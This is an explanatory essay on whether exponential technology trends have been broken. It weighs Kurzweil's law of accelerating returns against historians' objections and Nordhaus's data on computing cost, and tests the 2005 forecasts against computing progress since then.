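# Have exponential technological trends ever been broken? The historical record and what it implies for forecasts of machine intelligence

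## Kurzweil's claim and the historians' objection

In an exponential trend, a quantity grows by a constant percentage each year. Some measures of technology have grown exponentially for decades. The best known is the amount of computing a dollar buys. The inventor Ray Kurzweil holds that technological progress follows exponential curves, that wars and depressions do not disturb these curves, and that forecasters can use them to predict when machine intelligence will arrive. Several historians of technology reject this view, pointing to technologies that slowed, stalled or vanished, some because the design failed and others because people and institutions did not adopt them.

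### Exponential growth and S-curves

Suppose a dollar buys one calculation per second today, and this number grows by about 41 percent a year. It reaches 2 after two years, 4 after four, 32 after ten and 1,024 after twenty. Its doubling time, which is how long it takes to double at its current growth rate, is two years. At 2 percent a year, the doubling time would be 35 years.

On an ordinary chart, an exponential series looks flat for a long time, then seems to shoot upward at a point that depends on the scale of the vertical axis. On a logarithmic chart, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by ten, the same series is a straight line. A bend in the line means the growth rate has changed. A lasting change in either direction is a trend break, and a long period in which the measure stops improving or gets worse is a stall. If the line keeps curving upward, the percentage growth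 rate is itself rising. If that rate rises exponentially, the growth is double exponential, which is how Kurzweil describes computing.

Most growth in nature meets a limit. Rabbits in a new habitat multiply until food and space run out, and their numbers follow an S-curve, which rises slowly at first, then fast, then levels off. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, growth at any moment is proportional both to the amount already reached and to the share of the limit that remains. In symbols, dN/dt = rN(1 − N/L), where N is the amount, L the limit and r the initial growth rate. The table compares the series above with a logistic curve that starts the same way and has a limit of 1,000.

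| Year | Pure exponential | S-curve with a limit of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 | 31 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 970 |

After ten years the two curves differ by about 3 percent, less than the error in most historical data. Someone with only those ten years of data cannot tell which curve the data follow or where the limit lies.

### The law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. Kurzweil argues that in both, the methods produced by one stage help create the next, as when engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. He adds a second feedback for technology, in which people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, and the growth rate itself rises.

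Kurzweil accepts that any single technical approach, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve and eventually runs out. In his account, the overall trend stays exponential because new paradigms replace old ones. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he gave the example of vacuum tubes, which engineers made smaller every year until they could shrink them no further and still hold the vacuum. Computing then went on with transistors. He counts Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, as only the fifth paradigm of computing. He prefers to measure price-performance, which is how much of a capability, such as calculations per second, a constant dollar buys. The end of Moore's law, which he expected by 2019 at the latest, would therefore not count against his claim.

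A chain of S-curves adds up to an exponential only if each successor is ready by the time the old approach flattens and has a far higher ceiling. The mathematics of S-curves doesn't guarantee either condition. Kurzweil expects both to hold, arguing that each generation has better tools than the last, that human ingenuity and changing markets keep producing alternatives, and that computing had already switched to a new approach at least four times.

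Kurzweil has narrowed the scope of the law, but only partly. In 2001 he wrote that it "applies to all of technology, indeed to any true evolutionary process", though he thought information technologies gave the most precise measurements. He put the overall rate of technical progress at a doubling every ten years. By 2009 he was applying the law to computers and anything else whose information content can be measured, such as DNA sequencing. In the introduction to *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he states that "information technologies like computing" get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next easier to design. But he also credits the law there with exponential improvements across a very wide range of measures of human well-being.

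The claim that matters most for the historical record is that outside shocks, such as wars, plagues and depressions, do not disturb the trend. In the 2009 interview Kurzweil said of his computing chart that one does not see "any evidence of impact of the Great Depression, World War I or II", or of the Cold War. The investor Steve Jurvetson, who has added newer machines to the chart, calls the pace of innovation "exogenous to the economy", meaning that economic conditions do not set it. He grants that the sales, profits and adoption rates behind the points on the chart swing wildly, but his claim is about the best machine of each period, not how many people had one.

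Kurzweil's own theory makes this immunity somewhat surprising, because one of its two feedbacks depends on spending, and a depression cuts spending. If the curve did not slow in the 1930s, either computing escaped the cuts or money matters less than he supposes. He infers the immunity from a chart, so the claim is only as reliable as the chart's data.

Kurzweil's list of shocks does not include plagues, but the period his claim covers includes the Black Death. In 2001 he wrote that technological change had advanced at least exponentially "since the advent of technology". He also wrote that a thousand years ago exponential trends were still so flat that they looked like no trend at all. This makes the early part of his claim hard to test, because a plague that halted such a trend would leave little visible evidence.

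### What the historians dispute

The British historian David Edgerton, in *The Shock of the Old*, objects to timelines built from moments of invention, such as flight in 1903, nuclear power in 1945 and the internet in 1965. Technologies are usually used most heavily decades after their invention. Steam power, the emblem of the industrial revolution, was more important in 1900 than in 1800, in both relative and absolute terms. A list of firsts can also hide periods when progress stalled. Pilots flew the X-15 rocket plane at 6.7 times the speed of sound in the 1960s. Yet when NASA's unmanned X-43A flew for ten seconds in March 2004, one newspaper described a century of steady advance from the Wright brothers to seven times the speed of sound. The bomber that carried the X-43A aloft had also served in the X-15 programme.

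Edgerton writes in the chapter *Invention* that historians have studied the invention of only some of the technologies that later succeeded, while most inventions never find a use. Anyone who fits a curve to the survivors therefore risks selection bias, because the examples were chosen for their success. Kurzweil's chart avoids this problem if it is used only to show how good the best computer was each year. The problem arises if someone picks computing because its curve is smooth and then draws conclusions about technology in general.

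Vaclav Smil, a Czech-Canadian scientist who writes on energy and the history of technology, has described some of the missing cases. His book *Invention and Innovation* (2023) separates invention, creating something new, from innovation, introducing and mastering it. He writes that there "could be plenty of invention without commensurate innovation" (quoted in Yale Scientific). American Affairs' *Technological Stagnation Is a Choice*, a hostile review of the book, goes through his examples. Leaded petrol, the pesticide DDT and the refrigerants called CFCs spread widely and turned out to do harm. Airships, nuclear fission and supersonic flight never reached the position their promoters expected. Others, such as the hyperloop, a scheme for trains in near-vacuum tubes, have not arrived. These cases show that failure is common, but we can't use them to estimate how common, because Smil chose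 failures as deliberately as others choose successes.

Both men also deny that computing is typical. Edgerton accepts that progress in chips has been astonishing and puts it at a hundredfold per decade for forty-five years. That figure is too high if the standard is Moore's two-year doubling, which gives a 32-fold increase per decade, but the error does not affect his conclusion. He finds no such pace in motor cars or anywhere else, and writes that it "cannot stand for technical change in general". In *Moore's Curse*, published in IEEE Spectrum, Smil gives rates for other fields. American corn yields have risen by about 2 percent a year since 1950. The efficiency of steam turbogenerators rose by 1.5 percent a year during the twentieth century, and the light output per watt of indoor lamps rose by 2.6 percent a year between 1881 and 2014. Over fifty years, annual growth of 2 percent multiplies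 a quantity by 2.7, while doubling every two years multiplies it by more than 33 million.

Smil sometimes overstates what these figures prove. In an essay quoted in *What's so funny 'bout peace, love, and exponential economic growth?* he says that exponential growth "has not taken place" in agriculture, energy production or transport. But a yield that rises by 2 percent every year is growing exponentially, if slowly, and most of his numbers are evidence of slow growth rather than broken trends. His figures for travel do show a clear break. The speed of intercontinental passenger travel rose from about 35 kilometres per hour on the ocean liners of 1900 to 885 on the Boeing 707 in 1958, an average of 5.6 percent a year, and has barely changed since. Had that rate continued until 2014, airliners would have been flying at roughly 19,000 kilometres per hour.

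Another problem with Kurzweil's broader claim, that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, is that nobody knows how to measure that rate. Edgerton doubts that anyone can show a rise or a fall in invention for any period. The available counts do not show steep growth. American residents received between 30,000 and 50,000 patents a year from 1910 to 1990, with no great rise even though the population and economy grew much larger. The number of new drugs approved in the United States each year roughly doubled between the 1960s and the 1990s, while the drug industry's research spending grew nearly twentyfold. Edgerton warns that patents are a poor guide, since most turn out to be worthless and many advances are never patented. The figures do not refute acceleration, but they provide no quantitative support for Kurzweil's claim.

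The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann makes a similar point in *Singular Simplicity* (2008) by comparing his life since 1956 with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aircraft, plastics, nuclear power, computers and antibiotics, and in those years child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 percent. He thinks he has seen less change. This is thin evidence, because a different list of inventions would give a different answer. Kurzweil's 2024 book lists smartphones, language models and a 99.997 percent fall in the cost of sequencing a human genome since 2005. Nordmann's remarks on Moore's law are more persuasive. Chipmakers adopted the law as their road map and spent vast sums to meet it, so its regularity is partly a result of planning. Brain research and medicine have no such plan, and he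 sees no reason to expect them to advance at the same exponential rate.

The historian Michael Bess argues in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* that all real exponential processes "ultimately exhaust themselves or disrupt themselves". He compares technology to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms. The number of splitting atoms keeps doubling until the fuel is gone or the explosion blows it apart. He also tries to show that Kurzweil's view leads to an absurd result. If the first doubling of progress takes 14 years, the next 7, the next 3.5 and so on, the fifteenth takes about eight hours.

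That second argument fails. Bess's intervals halve at every step and add up to 28 years, after which growth would be infinite. An exponential has a constant doubling time, so at one doubling per decade, the fifteenth doubling takes ten years, just as the first did. Even a double exponential stays finite at every date. Kurzweil did contribute to the confusion, since according to *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, he mistakes the curve in his own chart of evolutionary milestones for an exponential when it is a hyperbola, which does reach infinity at a fixed date.

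The chain reaction is the better argument, and others have generalised it. The economist Diane Coyle, in *Growth and civilisation*, draws a similar point from Smil's book on growth, that physics sets limits and so almost everything follows an S-curve. Theodore Modis, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, estimates how much growth remains. He takes the "knee" of Kurzweil's curve, where growth appears to turn steep, as the point where an S-curve begins to fall below its exponential, and concludes that only about ten times the growth already achieved can follow. But an exponential has no knee, because the apparent bend moves with the scale of the chart. Kurzweil agrees that every paradigm saturates and that matter and energy set a final limit, but he expects that limit to become an issue only within a couple of centuries. The disagreement is therefore over whether new paradigms will keep replacing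 saturated ones until then, which general reasoning about growth does not settle.

### Design failures and diffusion barriers

Technologies stall for different reasons, and the reason affects what a stall implies. In a design failure, engineers cannot make the technology itself cheap, safe or good enough. A diffusion barrier is something outside the technology that slows its spread from first use to general use, such as law, missing skills, public opposition or the cost of changing over. The *American Affairs* review makes nearly the same distinction between a "physical" theory of stagnation, which it attributes to Smil, and a "social" one, which it associates with the investor Peter Thiel.

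The airship's decline shows how hard it can be to separate the effects of law and public fear from those of competing technology. The *Hindenburg*'s designers had intended to fill it with inert helium, but a 1927 American law kept them from getting it, so they used flammable hydrogen. The airship burned in New Jersey in 1937, 36 people died, and newsreels showed the fire in cinemas across the country. Yet aeroplanes were gaining range and speed so quickly that, as the reviewer concedes, airships would have lost most of their trade anyway.

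Early electric cars are also a mixed case. For a short time around 1900, petrol cars were less common in the United States than either steam or electric ones, and electric vehicles made up about a fifth of Berlin's motor taxis between 1907 and 1918. Electric cars lost partly because their batteries were troublesome to maintain, which was a design fault, and partly because drivers could not charge them beyond the reach of the electrical network, which was a limit of infrastructure. Edgerton, who tells this story, would object to calling every such outcome "resistance". No society can accept everything that inventors offer, and choosing one technology means turning down others.

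The use of a technology can also decline without any loss of knowledge. After the Soviet Union broke up, Moldova lost 60 percent of its output, and by 2001 people there had returned to spinning wheels, hand looms and wooden grape presses, though nobody had forgotten how textile mills work. A chart of the world's best machines would not show this collapse, because it doesn't track which machines people actually use.

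If no successor appears, a design failure damages Kurzweil's claim more than a diffusion barrier does, because his law depends on successors. A diffusion barrier does not change the performance of the best available device, but it undermines any forecast of what people will do with it. It may also slow the device's improvement over time, since buyers fund further research.

### The narrower law

A defender of Kurzweil can answer much of this by pointing to the 2024 wording. If the law covers only information technologies, then aircraft, corn and steam turbines are irrelevant. Bits have no minimum weight and need no fixed amount of steel, so engineers can keep shrinking whatever represents them, while an aeroplane has to carry people of a given size through air of a given density. Smil would accept most of this contrast.

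The reply is sound, but it weakens Kurzweil's argument in three ways. First, it limits the evidence to one family of technologies over about 140 years, because even rough estimates of computing price-performance go back only to the 1880s. He can no longer use evolution since the first cells as support. Second, it requires a definition of information technology that can be applied in advance. If a technology qualifies only once its curve has turned out to be exponential, no evidence could refute the law. Third, the law then covers less of the future he describes. He expects microscopic robots to travel through the capillaries of the brain and link it to computers. Those robots would have to be manufactured, regulators would have to approve them and patients would have to want them. In these respects they are more like aircraft and drugs than like calculations per second.

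### Three questions for every case

The question "Did the shock break the trend?" is too vague to test. Suppose a quantity stands at 100 and is growing by 3 percent a year when a war cuts it to 80. Thirty years later, it may have returned to its old path and reached 243. It may instead have grown by 3 percent throughout without making up the loss, and reached 194. Or its growth may have slowed to 1.5 percent, leaving it at 125. Someone who looks only at the growth rate will see no break in the second case, even though the quantity is still a fifth below its old path. It is clearer to ask three separate questions.

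- Did the level recover after the shock, so that the quantity returned to the path it would otherwise have followed?
- Did the growth rate persist, whatever happened to the level?
- Did the measure still track what people cared about? Nordmann notes that laboratories can extract more and more measurements from a drop of blood, while doctors already have more such data than they can profitably use. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that computing power equal to the brain's is "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence, so a perfectly straight line in calculations per dollar could still leave the thing he was forecasting undecided.

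## Computing power per dollar from 1850 to 2000

Kurzweil's claim that wars and depressions do not disturb technological trends rests mostly on one series, the amount of computing that a constant dollar buys. The data after 1945 are good and show very fast growth through several changes of technology. The data before 1945, the period that includes both world wars and the Depression, are few and rough, and the main estimates of progress in those years differ by a factor of several hundred.

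### Kurzweil's chart and his model

Kurzweil plotted 49 well-known twentieth-century calculators and computers by the number of instructions per second that $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation. The machines range from electromechanical census tabulators to the personal computers of the 1990s. The points curved upward even on a logarithmic scale. By his estimate, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

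He explains the curve with a short mathematical model, which he sets out most clearly in an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). In it, V is computing power in calculations per second per unit of cost, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, t is time, and the c's are constants. Kurzweil first assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge:

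V = c₁W

He then assumes that better computers help engineers learn faster, so that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge then grows in proportion to itself, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), an ordinary exponential with a constant doubling time.

An ordinary exponential does not reproduce the upward curve, so Kurzweil adds spending on computing, N, and assumes that it too grows exponentially, as N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to both spending and computing power:

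dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

The solution is W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)]. This is a double exponential.

To match the twentieth-century data, Kurzweil uses the formula

log₁₀(S) = 6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00

where S is calculations per second per $1,000. It gives these values:

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
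| 1940 | 0.06 | 2.5 years |
| 1980 | 94,000 | 1.5 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |

Over the periods he uses, the formula's doubling time averages 2.8 years (1910–1950) and 2.0 years (1950–1966), close to the figures he gives for the machines themselves. If extended forward, the formula reaches 10¹⁶, his 2005 estimate for the human brain, around 2023.

Kurzweil's formula fits his data better than it fits his explanation. In his model, the growth rate of computing power is proportional to spending. The growth rate in the formula rises by a factor of 20.40/6.00, or 3.4, over the century, so spending on computing should also have risen only 3.4-fold, or about 1.2 percent a year. It rose far more. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) estimates that computers, software and office equipment grew from 0.1 percent of the capital stock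 in 1945 to 2.3 percent in 2000, and that the share of calculating machines in 1900 was about a twentieth of the 1945 share. These rough figures imply that the share alone rose several hundredfold, while the capital stock itself was growing. The model could still hold if each extra dollar bought less new knowledge than the one before, but Kurzweil's equations don't include these diminishing returns.

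By the same equations, a depression that halved spending on computing would double the doubling time for as long as it lasted. Kurzweil avoids this result by assuming that N grows smoothly. He treats the Depression as a weak cycle around an exponential economy that later "snaps back" to its old path. His model therefore assumes that shocks do not matter, so it cannot serve as evidence for that claim.

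Small changes to the assumptions also greatly change the shape of the curve. If knowledge grew at a rate proportional to its own square (dW/dt = W²), it would become infinite in a finite time. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* rejects this possibility, partly because matter and energy are finite and partly because Kurzweil thinks the data match a double exponential. The case for a double exponential therefore depends heavily on how good the data are.

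### Nordhaus's measurements

Nordhaus measured the same trend from better records. His unit is the speed of a person working by hand, who takes about seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. A Victorian adding machine and a modern computer do very different work, so he linked several measures in a chain. For machines up to about 1944, he started from the time they took to add. For those from the Second World War to about 1975, he used a formula by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation that combines word length, memory, calculation time, and input and output time. For later machines, he used benchmark tests, which time a computer on a fixed set of tasks. One set, from 2000, included chess, face recognition and fluid dynamics.

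Errors could have built up along such a chain. To check, a colleague had an ordinary Dell computer perform a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. Measured directly, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person working by hand, close to the chained index's figure of 410 billion. The estimate of the total gain is therefore fairly reliable, at least for arithmetic, though the test cannot show in which decades the gain occurred.

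Measuring the trend back to 1850 depends on data about early machines. Nordhaus found data on 32 technologies from before 1940, and he considers the price and performance figures for 12 of them reasonably reliable. Estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three. To calculate the cost of computing, he spread each machine's price over its working life, allowing for interest and depreciation, and added estimates of running costs.

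The table gives his figures for the median machine of each period. The growth rates are logarithmic and measure the change from the previous period. At a logarithmic rate of 45 percent a year, a quantity grows by 57 percent a year and doubles in about 18 months.

| Period | Speed (by hand = 1) | Cost of a million units of computing power (2006 dollars) | Speed, percent a year | Cost, percent a year |
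|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 1 | 458 | – | – |
| Late 19th century | 6.5 | 146 | 6.2 | −3.8 |
| 1900–1939 | 18 | 92 | 2.4 | −1.1 |
| 1940–1949 | 1,670 | 26 | 19.0 | −5.3 |
| 1950–1959 | 118,000 | 0.76 | 47.2 | −38.9 |
| 1960–1969 | 2.9 million | 0.034 | 44.0 | −42.7 |
| 1970–1979 | 75 million | 0.0006 | 24.9 | −31.1 |
| 1980–1989 | 150 million | 0.00005 | 7.9 | −28.8 |
| 1990–1999 | 40 billion | 0.00000002 | 53.7 | −74.2 |

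The published article lists the cost for the 1950s as $76.40. This must be a misprint for $0.76, because only the lower figure fits the growth rates that Nordhaus calculates from it.

Progress was slow before the Second World War. Nordhaus thinks it was probably close to the average productivity growth of the whole economy. In 1909 the Burroughs company, which made adding machines, advertised that a clerk using one could add a column of figures six times as fast as by hand. In 1946 the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan competed in Tokyo against a champion abacus user from the Japanese postal ministry. The abacus user took an average of 75 seconds to add fifty numbers, and the calculator operator took 120.

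Calculating machines nevertheless spread quickly in these years. Manufacturers made about 6,700 of them in the 1890s, 120,000 in the following decade and 780,000 between 1911 and 1920. Offices were buying many more machines while performance per dollar hardly changed, so a chart of price-performance would omit most of the change in calculation during this period.

Nordhaus also ran a regression that estimates a separate growth rate for each decade after 1945. Before 1945 the cost of computing fell by 0.6 percent a year, with a standard error of 1.0, so the decline is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Between 1945 and 1955 it fell by 45 percent a year. In a test for the date of the change, 1944 was the most likely year, but the data do not rule out the years around it.

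Growth after the war was uneven too. The annual fall in cost slowed to 43 percent in 1955–1965, 36 percent in 1965–1975 and 22 percent in 1975–1985, then jumped to 74 percent in 1985–1995 and was 61 percent after that. Nordhaus could not find the cause of the slowdown. By 1985 computing power per dollar was nearly eight years behind the 1945–1955 trend, so a forecast based on that trend would have been about thirty times too high. Faster growth closed the gap by about 2000, which means the slowdown would hardly have affected a forecast over half a century.

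These figures do support one of Kurzweil's main points, that new technologies arrived in time to keep the trend going. Cost per calculation fell by an average of 37 percent a year between 1945 and 1980, as computers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to microprocessors. The rapid fall began two decades before Moore made his forecast. But Nordhaus adds that the gains of the last three decades before his study came from improving a single basic technology, the microprocessor, so those decades offer less evidence about the arrival of new technologies than their length suggests.

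### Why estimates of pre-war progress differ

Kurzweil's formula implies that computing power per dollar grew about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940. In *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec charts 150 machines and describes a thousandfold gain over manual methods in the same forty years. *The Progress of Computing* (2002), an earlier version of Nordhaus's study, puts the gain at perhaps tenfold over the whole century before the Second World War.

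The estimates nearly agree for the period after the war, so the dispute is almost entirely about the mechanical age. Between 1940 and 1980, the formula gives a gain of 1.5 million-fold and Moravec gives a millionfold. Nordhaus's average of 37 percent a year implies a gain of about 420,000-fold between 1945 and 1980.

Moravec, Kurzweil and Nordhaus measured different things, which explains part of the gap. Moravec's thousandfold figure is for the speed of calculation, while Kurzweil and Nordhaus divide speed by cost, and Nordhaus includes the cost of running the machine as well as buying it. Nordhaus's table also describes typical machines, whereas Kurzweil chose famous ones. These differences cannot explain the whole gap, since even the best machines before the war were, by Nordhaus's measure, only between ten and 100 times as fast as a person working by hand.

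The 1940 end date also matters because the first relay computers in Nordhaus's data date from 1939. A comparison that stops at 1940 can include the start of the new era, while his 1900–1939 group mostly leaves it out. Fitting a smooth curve to the whole century adds to the effect, because the curve's growth rate cannot change abruptly. If growth jumped in the 1940s, the curve will spread some of the jump over the preceding decades.

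The formula also starts very low, at 0.00001 calculations per second per $1,000 in 1900. At that rate, a machine that could do one addition a second would have cost $100 million in Kurzweil's constant dollars. Either his unit of calculation is a much bigger operation than an addition, or his curve starts far too low and exaggerates the later growth. Early machines are also hard to rate. The tabulator that Herman Hollerith built for the 1890 census could count punched cards but could not subtract, multiply or divide, so any figure for its "calculations per second" involves a good deal of judgement.

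Kurzweil's and Moravec's estimates do not corroborate each other, because Kurzweil's sources for the later version of his chart, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, include Moravec's machine data. Nordhaus began from the same data, found little documentation and some inaccuracies, and went back to original records. His pre-war estimate is the best documented of the three. He warns that it is subject to large errors, but threefold errors in the figures for individual machines would not turn a tenfold gain into one of several thousand.

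If Nordhaus is right, computing power per dollar was barely growing, so the Depression had almost nothing to interrupt and the flat record of those years is weak evidence of immunity. Even if Kurzweil is right, a chart like his would be a poor way to detect an interruption. Suppose computing power per dollar was doubling every three years and all progress stopped for five years in the 1930s. The curve would end up lower by a factor of 3.2, which is about how much estimates for a single early machine differ. On a logarithmic chart covering the formula's full range from 1900 to 2000, the shift would take up less than 4 percent of the height.

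### One bend or a steady curve

Nordhaus and Kurzweil also disagree about the shape of the trend. Nordhaus sees two periods with very different growth rates and a break between them, while Kurzweil sees a single curve that steepens throughout. Nordhaus's test for a break does not settle the disagreement, because it compares a broken line with a straight one, and a steadily steepening curve is not straight either.

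*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) compared the possible shapes directly, using six series: data storage per unit of volume, the capacity of communication links, the speed of calculation, and a cost-adjusted version of each. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. Each series includes only technologies that beat every earlier one on that measure.

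They first fitted a family of curves with an adjustable shape parameter. At zero the curve is a plain exponential, and below zero it grows faster than any exponential and reaches infinity at a fixed date, as a hyperbola does. The best-fitting value was below zero in all six series, by a statistically significant margin. A curve with one sudden change in growth rate also fit every series significantly better than a plain exponential. On these data, information technology has not had a constant growth rate over the long run.

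They could not establish what shape computing power per dollar has followed instead. They compared the hyperbola, Kurzweil's double exponential and two exponentials joined at a break, using a score that penalises a curve for each extra parameter. The joined exponentials scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the hyperbola scored better than the double exponential in four, but the differences were too small to rank the curves. The curves lie close together where there are data but diverge widely when extended a few decades into the future.

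Nagy and colleagues are wary of giving historical meaning to breakpoints chosen by a computer, and unlike Nordhaus they do not treat theirs as technological revolutions. They point out that anyone who allows two trends has no reason to rule out a third. This is a fair warning, but a double exponential requires the growth rate to keep rising, and in Nordhaus's data it fell for three decades after 1955. A jump in the 1940s, a slowdown and another jump in the 1980s describe his figures better than a smooth curve does.

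Data that include only records are also a weak test of whether the trend was immune to shocks. A record can never decrease, so a shock would appear at worst as a flat stretch, and even a flat stretch would be hard to see among the early records, which are years apart.

### Which trend is Moore's law?

After 1965 the number of transistors on a chip is much easier to count, but people have disagreed about what Moore's law predicts. Ilkka Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* traces how its meaning changed. In 1965 Moore observed that the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component doubled every year, and he predicted 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he switched to the most complex chips in existence and lengthened the expected doubling time to about two years. During the 1980s other people began to quote 18 months, a figure that even Nordhaus attributes to Moore, and in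 the 1990s they applied it to processor power and then to computing power at a fixed cost.

Tuomi also questions how Moore checked his own prediction. By Moore's account in 1975, larger chips and smaller components explained a 640-fold increase in components per chip since 1959. His prediction required a 64,000-fold increase, and he credited the remaining factor of 100 to "circuit and device cleverness". His latest example, a new chip, stored only 16,384 bits, and Intel stopped making it after a few months. Intel released its first 64-kilobit memory chip in 1979. Tuomi concludes that the law "never was valid" and that it owes its reputation to flexible definitions and selective evidence.

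Kurzweil's 2001 essay offers an answer to much of this. He preferred speed per dollar to transistor counts because it also captures improvements in computer design. By that measure, growth was fast whether or not chips kept to Moore's timetable, and Nordhaus later confirmed the fast growth for the years after 1945. Computing power that doubles every two years still grows exponentially, even if someone has misquoted the doubling time as 18 months.

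The answer supports the claim that growth is rapid, but it is less useful for forecasting a date because the total increase depends heavily on the doubling time. Over thirty years, doubling every 18 months gives a millionfold increase, while doubling every two years gives a 33,000-fold increase.

This defence does not answer another of Tuomi's arguments, that chips improved as they did because of unusual economic conditions. For decades manufacturers could sell almost any improvement they could produce, so the supply of technology set the pace and the needs of users hardly mattered. If so, the trend looked independent of the economy because demand never ran short, and it could slow if that changed.

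### The war and the electronic computer

Early electronic computers replaced moving parts with vacuum tubes, which made them much faster. Haigh and Ceruzzi (2021) note that electronic logic units worked thousands of times faster than electromechanical ones.

Governments at war paid for much of this step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing* calls Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, the birthplace of the electronic digital computer. The US Army, which needed firing tables for artillery, paid the University of Pennsylvania to build ENIAC, usually described as the first general-purpose electronic computer. The builders finished it after the war ended. Nordhaus dates the main elements of modern computing, including vacuum-tube circuits and stored programs, to around the time of the war.

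His figures suggest why military money may have mattered. The typical machine of the 1940s was 94 times as fast as that of 1900–1939, but so expensive that the cost of each calculation fell only to a little over a quarter of its earlier level. A company adding up ledgers would have gained little from one, but an army that needed results quickly had reason to pay for speed whatever each calculation cost. Once the first machines existed, the cost fell by 39 percent a year into the 1950s, and commercial buyers could follow the military.

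This does not prove that the war caused the break. Vacuum tubes were decades old by 1939, when the physicist John Atanasoff was already working on an electronic calculating machine at Iowa State College, before the United States entered the war. Engineers might well have built electronic computers in peacetime, perhaps several years later, though nobody can measure the delay.

If the war brought the electronic computer forward, it had a lasting effect on the trend, whatever it did to productivity in the wider economy. A shift of several years matters because Kurzweil uses the curve to predict when things will happen. It matters even if, as he could argue, the change from relays to vacuum tubes is the kind of succession his law predicts and the war affected only its timing. If a surge of spending can bring a successor technology forward, a long shortage of money could delay one.

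## Computing power per dollar since 2000

Kurzweil fitted his formula to twentieth-century machines and published it in 2005, so it can be tested against later ones. Computing power per dollar has kept growing exponentially since then, but more slowly than he forecast. Ordinary processors have improved much more slowly than before 2005, and most of the growth has come from chips designed for graphics and AI.

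### The forecast for 2023

The formula in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gives 4.9 × 10¹⁰ calculations per second per $1,000 for 2005 and 1.1 × 10¹⁶ for 2023, a gain of about 220,000-fold, or roughly one doubling a year. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil reports that a dollar in 2023 bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation. That is still a doubling every 16 months, but the total gain is about a twentieth of what the formula predicted.

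The level of computing power per dollar was even further off. In *AI escape velocity*, an interview with the venture capital firm Bessemer, Kurzweil put the latest machine on his chart, a Google computer, at 130 billion calculations per second per dollar. At that rate, $1,000 bought 1.3 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, about an eightieth of the forecast. Part of the gap already existed in 2005, when the same data imply a level only a quarter as high as the formula's. Inflation explains a little more if the formula uses 2005 dollars. The chart uses 2023 dollars, and American consumer prices rose by about 55 percent between those years, so adjusting for inflation would reduce the shortfall to about fiftyfold.

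The formula reaches 1.3 × 10¹⁴ in 2017, so by 2023 real machines were six years behind it. If computing power per dollar keeps doubling every 16 months, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in about 2031. The text of the 2005 book was more cautious than its appendix. The text forecast 10¹⁷ for the early 2030s, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), while the formula reaches that level around 2026. At the 16-month pace, machines would reach it in about 2036, later than even the cautious forecast.

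The formula also predicted far more acceleration than occurred. Its doubling time falls from 1.1 years in 2005 to 0.9 in 2023, but the actual average was 1.3 years, which matches the formula's doubling time for about 1991. Kurzweil's own figures do show some acceleration, since they imply an average doubling time of 1.6 years between 1939 and 2005. He now describes the trend as an ordinary exponential, which has a constant doubling time. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he called it "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph".

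Kurzweil nevertheless writes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". He can say this partly because he has cut his estimate of the brain's capacity from 10¹⁶ calculations per second to 10¹⁴, which $1,000 could buy in 2023. The lower estimate may be better, since nobody knows how much computation a brain performs, but reaching it is not evidence that his original curve was right.

### Why ordinary processors slowed

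For about three decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. The engineer Robert Dennard explained why in 1974, and the relationship is called Dennard scaling. The power a transistor uses is proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it has to move), the square of its voltage, and how often it switches. If engineers shrink every dimension by 30 percent, each transistor takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on a chip. Capacitance and voltage each fall by 30 percent, and the transistor can switch about 40 percent faster. Its power falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half, so the chip produces no more heat than before, even with twice as many transistors.

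This stopped working around 2004, because at still lower voltages transistors leaked too much current when they were switched off. If voltage stays the same, the calculation becomes 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, or about 1. Each transistor uses as much power as before, so a chip with twice as many needs twice the power. Manufacturers could not remove that much heat, so they stopped raising clock speeds, the number of steps a processor takes each second. Instead, they put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Extra cores help only with work that programmers can divide among them. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast.

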